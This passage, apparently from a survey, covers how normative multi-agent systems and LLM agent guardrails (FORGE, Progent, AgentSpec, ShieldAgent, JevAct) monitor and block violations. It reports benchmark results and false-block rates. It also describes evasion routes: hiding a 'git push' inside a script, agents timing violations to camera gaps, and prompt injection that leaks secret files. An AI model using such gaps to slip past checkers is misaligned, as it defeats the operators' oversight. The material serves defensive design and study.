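Criado and Such tested the algorithms in simulated buildings with randomly generated corridors and cameras, where robots moved at random. Large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots, and small ones had up to 10 offices and 5 robots. They ran each simulation 100 times, with 100 steps per run. Full reconstruction was too slow for most of the large buildings. The table gives the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. In the columns for approximate reconstruction, the first number is for identified violations and the second is for discovered ones.

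| Corridors with cameras | Large: observed actions only | Large: approximate | Small: observed actions only | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In large buildings, the biggest gain was 26 percentage points, when 60 per cent of the corridors had cameras. None of the monitors detected anything when there were no cameras.

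Reconstruction works best when agents have few options. In another test, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors. In large buildings with as few corridors as offices, approximate reconstruction raised detection from 51 to 98 per cent. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it raised detection only from 42 to 56 per cent, including discovered violations.

Another set of simulations, repeated 1,000 times, used randomly generated agents, actions and norms. Some actions were possible only if other agents performed certain actions at the same time. In small populations where the monitor observed 20 per cent of actions, it detected 23 per cent of violations without reconstruction, 37 per cent with the approximate method and 50 per cent with the full one. The full method does better because it considers the agents' actions together.

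In larger populations, approximate reconstruction detected 44 per cent of violations even when the monitor could not observe any ordinary actions, because it could always observe when an agent did nothing. Criado and Such compare this to a network monitor that can tell which computers have sent data but cannot read the data.

With reconstruction, the monitor never accuses an innocent agent if its assumptions are true, but the assumptions are strong. The monitor must know every agent, every action and its exact effects. In the example, every robot also has to move in every step. If *r*2 could have stayed in *d* unobserved, the monitor would no longer have evidence against it. In an open system, a newcomer may be able to do something that the designer did not list, which can make the inference wrong.

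The robots also moved at random and did not try to avoid detection. A robot that knew where the cameras were could take a forbidden corridor only when no camera covered it and the office it was leaving also had a permitted exit, so that its later position would not prove a violation. Detection rates for such robots would probably be lower.

### Central and distributed monitoring

Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by intersecting their results, so somebody has to collect them in one place. On the narrow road, the three results are useless if they stay in three separate devices.

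*Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys ways to organise monitoring. A central monitor receives all the observations, so it can check any norm that can be checked from them. But if it fails, all monitoring stops, and a break-in exposes all the information. Distributed monitors reduce both risks and can work in parallel, but they have to exchange messages and keep their data consistent.

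Distributing the monitoring among several monitors can also delay detection. Dastani and colleagues describe designs where every monitor can contact every other, and others where monitors can communicate only along a given network. Messages take time in both, so the monitors detect violations some time after they occur. The delay matters little if the response is a fine, but it may make it impossible to block the violation.

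A distributed monitor can observe as much as a central one, because its parts can share what they know, as Testerink's institutions do about permits. Neither kind of monitor can observe the south gate, where no data exist. With either kind, an operator may need approximation or reconstruction to deal with missing data.

Some norms cannot be checked even with complete data, because checking them takes too much computation. Dastani and colleagues report a suggestion that designers of very large systems guarantee only a certain probability of detection and adjust the sanctions accordingly. This is reasonable when the monitor checks at random and agents cannot predict the checks, but a fixed gap in monitoring, like the south gate, does not provide a guaranteed probability of detection.

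Dastani and colleagues also observe that most designs for normative systems treat the monitor as an abstract facility and seldom implement it. They say that influential platforms, including AMELI, often lack a concrete monitor. This criticism seems harsh for AMELI, whose scene managers check every message against a script, but it is fairer for events outside the conversation, which AMELI cannot observe.

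### Who pays when agents monitor each other

An operator can avoid installing sensors by letting the agents monitor one another. Agents are often well placed to do this. For example, the buyer of a book, unlike the marketplace, knows which edition arrived. But monitoring takes time or money, and Dastani and colleagues ask why an agent should cooperate.

Suppose that checking a suspicious listing costs a trader 1 credit and saves the marketplace's 100 traders 20 credits in total, divided equally. The check is worthwhile for the group, but the trader who does it pays 1 credit and gains only 0.2, so each trader would prefer somebody else to do it.

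The organisation can pay for successful checks by passing on the fines. Suppose an inspection costs the inspecting agent 2 credits and the fine is 50. If a share *v* of passengers travel without tickets, an inspection earns 50*v* on average, so it is profitable only when

50*v* > 2, or *v* > 0.04

Once fewer than 4 in 100 passengers travel without tickets, agents that care only about money stop inspecting, and violations can increase again. Fines alone therefore cannot pay for the monitoring needed to keep violations below this level. The organisation could instead pay for every inspection, perhaps from an entry fee. It would need evidence that the inspections took place, because an agent could collect the payment and report no violations without inspecting anyone. The organisation could test for this by planting a few violations and checking which agents report them.

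Agents may also have reasons to report falsely. A seller benefits if the marketplace suspends a competitor, and a buyer may keep quiet about a seller who breaks the rules but offers low prices. A monitor that relies on such reports may no longer be correct in Bulling and colleagues' sense, which means it can accuse innocent agents as well as miss violations. A deposit that agents lose for false reports would help only if the organisation can tell which reports are false.

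People sometimes enforce norms even when they lose by doing so. Dastani and colleagues cite Berger and Hevenstone's field study of littering, which found this in three cultural settings. A trading program won't do this unless its maker designs it to, and the maker would bear the cost.

### Actions outside the organisation's channels

All these methods start from a list of possible actions. The most serious gaps come from actions that bypass the organisation, such as a sale that two traders arrange by e-mail.

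To block every violation of a norm, an organisation has to handle every action that could violate it, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. Sanctioning requires somewhat less, because an organisation can sanction an action it did not handle if that action leads to an observation that compliant behaviour would not produce. Criado and Such mention black-market deals, which the authorities cannot observe directly, although they can detect the money laundering that follows.

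In the book marketplace, a private sale may show up as a listing that the seller withdraws soon after a long exchange with a buyer. But the record would look the same if the seller had lost the book. Fining every such withdrawal would therefore punish some honest sellers, while fining none would let sellers avoid the marketplace's fees by completing their sales elsewhere.

How much the organisation has to mediate depends on the norm:

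| Norm | What has to pass through the organisation |
|---|---|
| No account on the site may fall below zero | Every operation that changes a balance |
| No seller may sell the same copy twice on the site | Every sale on the site |
| No seller may sell a copy elsewhere while it is listed | Every sale of the copy, wherever it takes place |
| Bidders may not tell each other their bids | Every channel between the bidders |

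The first two norms concern records that the organisation controls, so the operator can meet the requirement by removing other ways of changing them. The last norm is much harder to enforce because bidders need only one unmonitored channel to break it. The operator cannot close all such channels if the bidders run on their makers' machines. If it hosts the bidders itself, it can restrict their connections, but must also consider shared files and any outside service they can reach.

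To check that agents are isolated, an operator has to examine the system itself, for example by listing everything that one agent can write and another can read, and by trying to pass a message between two test agents. Reading the logs of the permitted channels is not enough, because they may look the same whether or not another channel exists. If the test message gets through, the agents are not isolated, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because it may have missed a channel.

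Where the operator cannot close the channels, the organisation can still regulate what the agents do with the information. The program in the simulated market did this by penalising firms for their output and market shares. An auctioneer could look for bidders who repeatedly take turns to win at low prices. The auctioneer can monitor a norm against this pattern because all the bids pass through the auction, but may punish bidders who have never communicated and miss those who share information without producing the pattern.

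## Interpreting free-form messages and tool calls

An organisation can apply a rule to an event only after something has classified that event. Suppose a buyer in the book marketplace writes: "Wrong edition. Send the right one by Friday or I want my money back." The marketplace has the complete message, but its rule about refund requests applies only if the message is a refund request.

### Abstract norms and concrete events

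People usually state norms in abstract terms. The marketplace might require a seller who sends the wrong book to refund the buyer promptly. No program can check this until a designer has refined it into something concrete:

| Abstract term | Concrete meaning on the site |
|---|---|
| Wrong book | The buyer scans a different ISBN from the one in the listing |
| Refund | A transfer of the full price from seller to buyer, with the order number |
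| Promptly | Within three days of the complaint |

Counts-as rules then connect the two levels while the system runs. For example, a transfer with the right amount and order number counts as a refund. *Governing Governance* (2017) argues that keeping the levels apart is practical because rule-writers can state norms briefly if other rules define the concepts. It cites Jones and Sergot's view that a legal system consists largely of such definitions. If the marketplace later accepts vouchers as refunds, the designer adds one counts-as rule, and every norm about refunds still works. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) also separates the levels, so that one abstract institution can run in physically different systems.

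The designer can refine a norm badly. For example, a copy with the right ISBN and half its pages missing is surely the wrong book, but the first row of the table doesn't cover it. Still, the designer does the difficult interpretation in advance, so the running system only compares values. This is possible because message formats are fixed. To demand ten units at 18 euros in AMELI, a buyer has to send a message in the exact format for demands. A message that fits no pattern has no effect, so the agent has to translate what it wants into the institution's vocabulary.

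When agents write in ordinary language, the organisation, rather than the sender, has to decide what kind of message was sent. The buyer's message about Friday is a complaint, an offer to accept a replacement and a conditional request for a refund. With a form, the buyer would have had to choose one of these. If the marketplace accepts free text, some component has to choose when the message arrives, and it may choose wrongly.

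### Tool calls

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are functions such as `refund(order, amount, account)`. A tool call is a request to run one of these functions, with a value for each argument. The software around the model reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. A rule checker sits between the request and the function:

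model → proposed call → checker → tool → result → model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls. All of an agent's external effects go through them, and a call has a fixed structure, unlike the text the model reasons with. A call to refund 20 euros on a particular order needs about as little interpretation as a message in AMELI.

This advantage disappears with general-purpose tools. Many agents can run any program or type any command, so the name of the tool is the same whether the program sorts a list or deletes a disk. A checker then has to interpret the program. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) includes a coding-agent rule that treats a command as publishing code if it contains the words `git push`. If the agent put those words in a script, the command to run the script would publish the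 same code without containing them.

A check can also err in the other direction, by flagging a program that would not break the norm. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) shows a program written to fetch a page from an unapproved website and print it, and a rule that correctly matches both features. But as it appears in the paper, the program stores the address as `url` and then reads `URL`, so it would stop with an error before contacting the site. The rule still matches because it examines the program's text, whereas the norm concerns what the program does.

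### A refund request, step by step

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete example from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy. The customer wants to cancel a flight reservation and get a refund. The policy, as the paper describes it, allows cancellation on four grounds: the ticket is business class, the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the customer has travel insurance, or the airline has cancelled a flight.

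1. **Collecting facts.** The agent looks up the reservation and the customer. The software copies the results into a separate record, the ledger: basic economy, booked on 11 May 2024, no insurance, 124 dollars paid by credit card.
2. **Interception.** The agent proposes `cancel_reservation` with the reservation's number. The software holds this call because it would change the airline's database. Lookups go through unchecked.
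3. **Extraction.** The checker uses the number in the call to find the reservation in the ledger.
4. **Rule check.** The customer owns the reservation, but none of the four grounds applies.
5. **Outcome.** The checker removes the call and gives the agent the reason. The customer asks to add insurance retroactively. The agent refuses and passes the customer to a human supervisor.

The benchmark scores this as a success, since the correct result is an unchanged reservation.

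The checker did not have to interpret the customer's words because the language model had already turned them into a tool call. If the model had picked another of the customer's reservations that was eligible for cancellation, these rules would have let the agent cancel the wrong trip. A checker would need the conversation to detect that mistake.

Checking the insurance rule also requires the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues tested their checker, FORGE, on the same airline's policy, and by their account insurance covers a cancellation only for reasons of health or weather. The reservation record doesn't contain the reason, so FORGE has to find it in what the customer wrote. In one type of task, the customer has booked by accident and tries to describe this as a change of plans. The rule that Uddin and colleagues describe accepts any insured reservation, so a customer who cancels to attend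 a party would get a refund under that rule but not under FORGE's.

Consent is also hard to classify. The airline requires the customer to confirm every change, but FORGE's rule accepts a confirmation anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, without linking it to a particular reservation. A "yes" to cancelling one flight therefore also counts as consent to cancelling another.

A checker also needs a policy for facts that nobody has established. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a checker that, among other things, tests whether a telephone company's agent has tried every required step before giving up. One step is to enable roaming, unless the customer isn't travelling. If nobody has asked about travel, a rule could wrongly assume that the customer isn't travelling and excuse the agent from this step. The model that prepares JevAct's checklists is therefore told not to treat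 a condition as ruled out just because nobody discussed it. The Utrecht railway made the same distinction between a record that someone has no ticket and the lack of any record.

### Rules fixed in advance

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition written as a short Python function, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the checker tests whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for approval. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the model reconsider.

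Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The researchers claim over 90 per cent, which matches the data if one leaves out two categories where the agent had not written the risky code. They inspected the flagged programs and let 58 harmless ones run, so the system stopped 275. Every instruction asked for something risky, so the test cannot measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

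They also tested a household robot agent on both hazardous and safe tasks. With the rules, it completed no hazardous task in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' runs took 10 to 25 seconds. Asking a person for approval takes much longer.

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls to a tool based on their arguments. For example, a rule might allow messages only to Alice. The checker blocks any call that no rule covers. Since every task needs different permissions, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver compares the old and new rules. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, and expansions need approval. Shi and colleagues define an expansion as a revision that allows strictly more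 calls, and treat all others as narrowing. A revision that swaps one permission for another therefore counts as narrowing, though it should need approval too.

Progent is mainly a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on one benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another, and Shi and colleagues say the agents remained as useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete, and that it does not check the text an agent writes to people.

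FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench four times with each of three language models, both with and without FORGE. All the agents had the company's written policy in their prompts. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 600 airline runs and 153 in 1,368 retail runs. The most common reasons were missing lookups or consent, ineligible cancellations, and wrong charges or refund destinations. With FORGE, task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for retail tasks. A typical decision took less than a millisecond. The average airline run took 71 seconds, about four seconds longer than without FORGE, and the average retail run took the same time.

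Task success is an imperfect measure of compliance, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these runs still got full marks.

FORGE guarantees compliance only with the rules it has, and those rules have gaps too. Both companies' policies require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues did not include this requirement in the Datalog rules. With FORGE running, agents made several calls at once in 34 per cent of the airline turns that contained any tool calls.

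### Models as classifiers

A second language model can judge facts that no database contains. The simplest method is to describe violations to it in prose. *CAST* (2026) uses such a prompt to prepare training data. The prompt counts skipping a required confirmation as a violation, but not choosing an unsuitable tool. It also instructs the model not to flag an old violation again on later turns, an error that occurred with the Utrecht railway's rule about leaving the train without a ticket.

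*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines models with formal rules. A language model extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, uses models and other tools to decide which of their conditions are true, and then runs a program to check the rules. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each has a learned weight. ShieldAgent compares the weighted results of taking and not taking the action, so it can allow an action despite a minor violation.

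The tests used web agents in six environments, such as a shop and a discussion forum. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe runs by attacking the agents, so these runs may differ from ordinary mistakes. ShieldAgent was right in about 91 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 4.0 to 5.6 per cent of safe runs, depending on the type of attack. It took 31 to 34 seconds per run. Giving GPT-4o the whole policy and asking for a verdict took 6 to 7 seconds, but accuracy was about 75 per cent. In a live test, ShieldAgent's feedback raised the share of completed tasks that followed the policy from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, a site for software projects, so about half of the completed tasks there still broke a rule.

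JevAct uses code to check facts in the database, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The model gives the probability of "yes", and JevAct counts the answer as "no" only when that probability is at most 5 per cent. This makes false blocks rarer but lets more doubtful actions through.

The researchers also removed any question that flagged more than 10 per cent of a tool's recorded calls, assuming it was too hard to answer from the available evidence. For the airline, this removed 17 of 86 questions. But they did not check whether the flagged calls were really violations. A question about a rule that agents often break would also be removed, although that is where a checker would be most useful.

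JevAct returns a rejected change to the agent at most twice and then lets the next attempt through unchecked. Its feedback is therefore advisory and cannot guarantee compliance. The feedback helped most on telephone support tasks, where the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. On airline tasks, this share rose for four models and fell for two.

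Models can also write the rules instead of judging each action. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. These stopped 87 per cent of risky programs and 96 per cent of hazardous household tasks. Some were too narrow and covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. Another was far too broad and banned all pouring to prevent spills, so the robot couldn't water a plant. But a person can read such a rule and correct it before the agent starts, which is harder with a model's judgement of a single conversation.

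The main results for two rule-based checkers and one that relies on models are:

| | AgentSpec, household robot | FORGE, customer service | ShieldAgent, web agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What classifies the action | Python functions | Datalog rules | Mainly models |
| Violations | No hazardous task completed | 246 calls blocked in 1,968 runs | About 91% of verdicts correct |
| Ordinary work | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Task success rose in both domains | 4.0–5.6% of safe runs wrongly flagged |
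| Added delay | About 1 ms per check | Under 1 ms per decision | 31–34 s per run |

The columns come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they suggest using fixed rules for whatever the records contain and models only for the rest.

### How many blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate checker can make more false blocks than correct ones if violations are rare. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are violations, and a checker catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

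| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the blocks, 95 of 293, are correct. At least half would be correct only if the checker wrongly flagged no more than 95 of the 9,900 permitted actions, just under 1 per cent. ShieldAgent's rates of 4.0 to 5.6 per cent, if they held for single actions, would produce 396 to 554 false blocks. If 10 per cent of the actions were violations, the original checker would make 950 correct blocks and 180 false ones. Tests with many violations, like most of those above, therefore make blocks look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

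The chance of a false block also grows with the number of actions in a task. If an honest task takes ten actions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

A second check of the flagged actions, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would leave about 90 correct blocks and only 4 false ones. But two models may well misread the same ambiguous sentence. *Think Before You Act* cites a study that found overlapping errors between the type of model it uses and other model judges. A person could review the 293 flagged actions instead, though that would delay all of them.

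The damage from a false block depends on whether the agent can recover. JevAct includes a check for agents that give up too early. For the airline agent, it flagged 26 per cent of the cases in which the agent handed over to a human and had otherwise solved the task, so the researchers switched it off for the airline. With FORGE, agents still completed the task in 160 of the 199 runs that contained a block. Palumbo and colleagues don't count the mistaken blocks, but for the combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked something, agents succeeded in 69.7 per cent of runs with FORGE and 38.6 per cent without it. The blocks therefore probably helped more than they hurt on these tasks.

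The results for LedgerAgent are less clear. Uddin and colleagues report both retail and telephone results for Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. LedgerAgent raised success on the retail tasks for all three models, but on the telephone tasks each model's average success rate in single attempts fell, in one case from 90.8 to 76.5 per cent. The test added the ledger and the checker together, so the checker may not have caused the drop. In nearly all the remaining failures on the telephone tasks, the agent didn't take an action it should have taken, which blocking can't correct.

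### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Some violations consist entirely of permitted actions. An agent may read a document from a supplier, read a confidential file, and send an e-mail outside the company. If the supplier's document contains an instruction to forward company secrets, the three steps together can leak the file. FORGE has a rule for this:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
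```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside, depends on an untrusted source, and depends on confidential data. Further rules pass the "untrusted" and "confidential" labels from each event to every event that depends on it. The agent sent out the secret file in all five trials with only a prompt telling it not to leak data, and in none with the blocking rule.

It is hard to tell what a message depends on, because nobody can observe which parts of its input a model used. FORGE therefore assumes that each new message depends on everything the model has received. After reading both files, the agent can't send an outside e-mail even to book a table for lunch. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, agents completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary tasks without FORGE and only 33.2 per cent under a strict policy of this kind. They completed 62.5 per cent under a more detailed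 policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and named its recipient.

Some rules have to limit the total across several calls. Suppose an agent in the book marketplace may refund up to 50 euros without approval and makes three refunds of 40 euros on one order. A checker that examines each call separately will allow all three. FORGE applies a cumulative limit to a coding agent by counting the lines it has changed since the last security scan and blocking further edits once there are more than 1,000. The designer of the refund rule also has to decide whether to add up refunds by order, by customer or by agent. If the limit is per agent, three agents can still refund 40 euros each on the same order.

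In other cases the order of the steps matters. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a company that wants its support agents to check the customer's entitlement, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, and only then offer a 50 per cent credit. Each step is ordinary, and a model could not guess the required order from its general training. A rule based on the interaction history can block a credit offered too early, but the checker must also recognise from the conversation that the agent has offered the extension and the customer has declined it.

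*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a model to interpret messages. Before each reply to the customer, the model compares the whole conversation with a diagram of the permitted workflow and advises the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the current position in the workflow and rejects steps that don't exist, so the system does not rely on the model's memory for either. This design resembles a scene in AMELI, except that a model decides which arrow in the diagram a free-form message matches.

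### What the newer systems take from the older ones

Like the earlier systems, the newer checkers use an intermediary, check actions before they take effect, and keep a record of past events. FORGE is especially close to the Utrecht language. It collects the facts about a proposed action, applies its rules until they produce nothing new, and refuses the action if the result includes `Deny`, much as an organisation written in the Utrecht language refuses a state with `viol⊥`. FORGE also requires stratified negation, which means that no fact may depend on its own absence. This prevents the endless loops that were possible in the Utrecht language.

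Roles are now used mainly to grant permissions. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five agents that study the side effects of drugs. An agent may query the official database of drug labels only on behalf of a user with the right role, and only after approval in the current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, no unauthorised queries got through. The agents answered correctly in all 15 runs with or without FORGE. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a role determines which skills and instructions an agent receives. Neither example involves duties that an agent takes on with a role, such as the midfielder's duty to join an attack in Moise+. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, by contrast, includes obligations in its basic definition of an institution.

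Obligations and sanctions are mostly missing. Systems usually block a call, return it with a reason, or ask a person. JevAct's check on giving up comes closest to enforcing a duty, because it reminds the agent of steps it still has to take. AgentSpec can run a prepared action when an agent finishes its task. Neither sets a deadline for a duty and a penalty for failing to fulfil it, as NPL can.

The newer systems also tend to assume that one company runs both the agent and the checker. The book marketplace could put a checker in front of its own tools, because every call arrives there, whoever built the agent. However, it would not have access to the conversation between a buying program and its owner, so it could check that a refund goes to the account that paid, but not whether the owner had agreed to the purchase.
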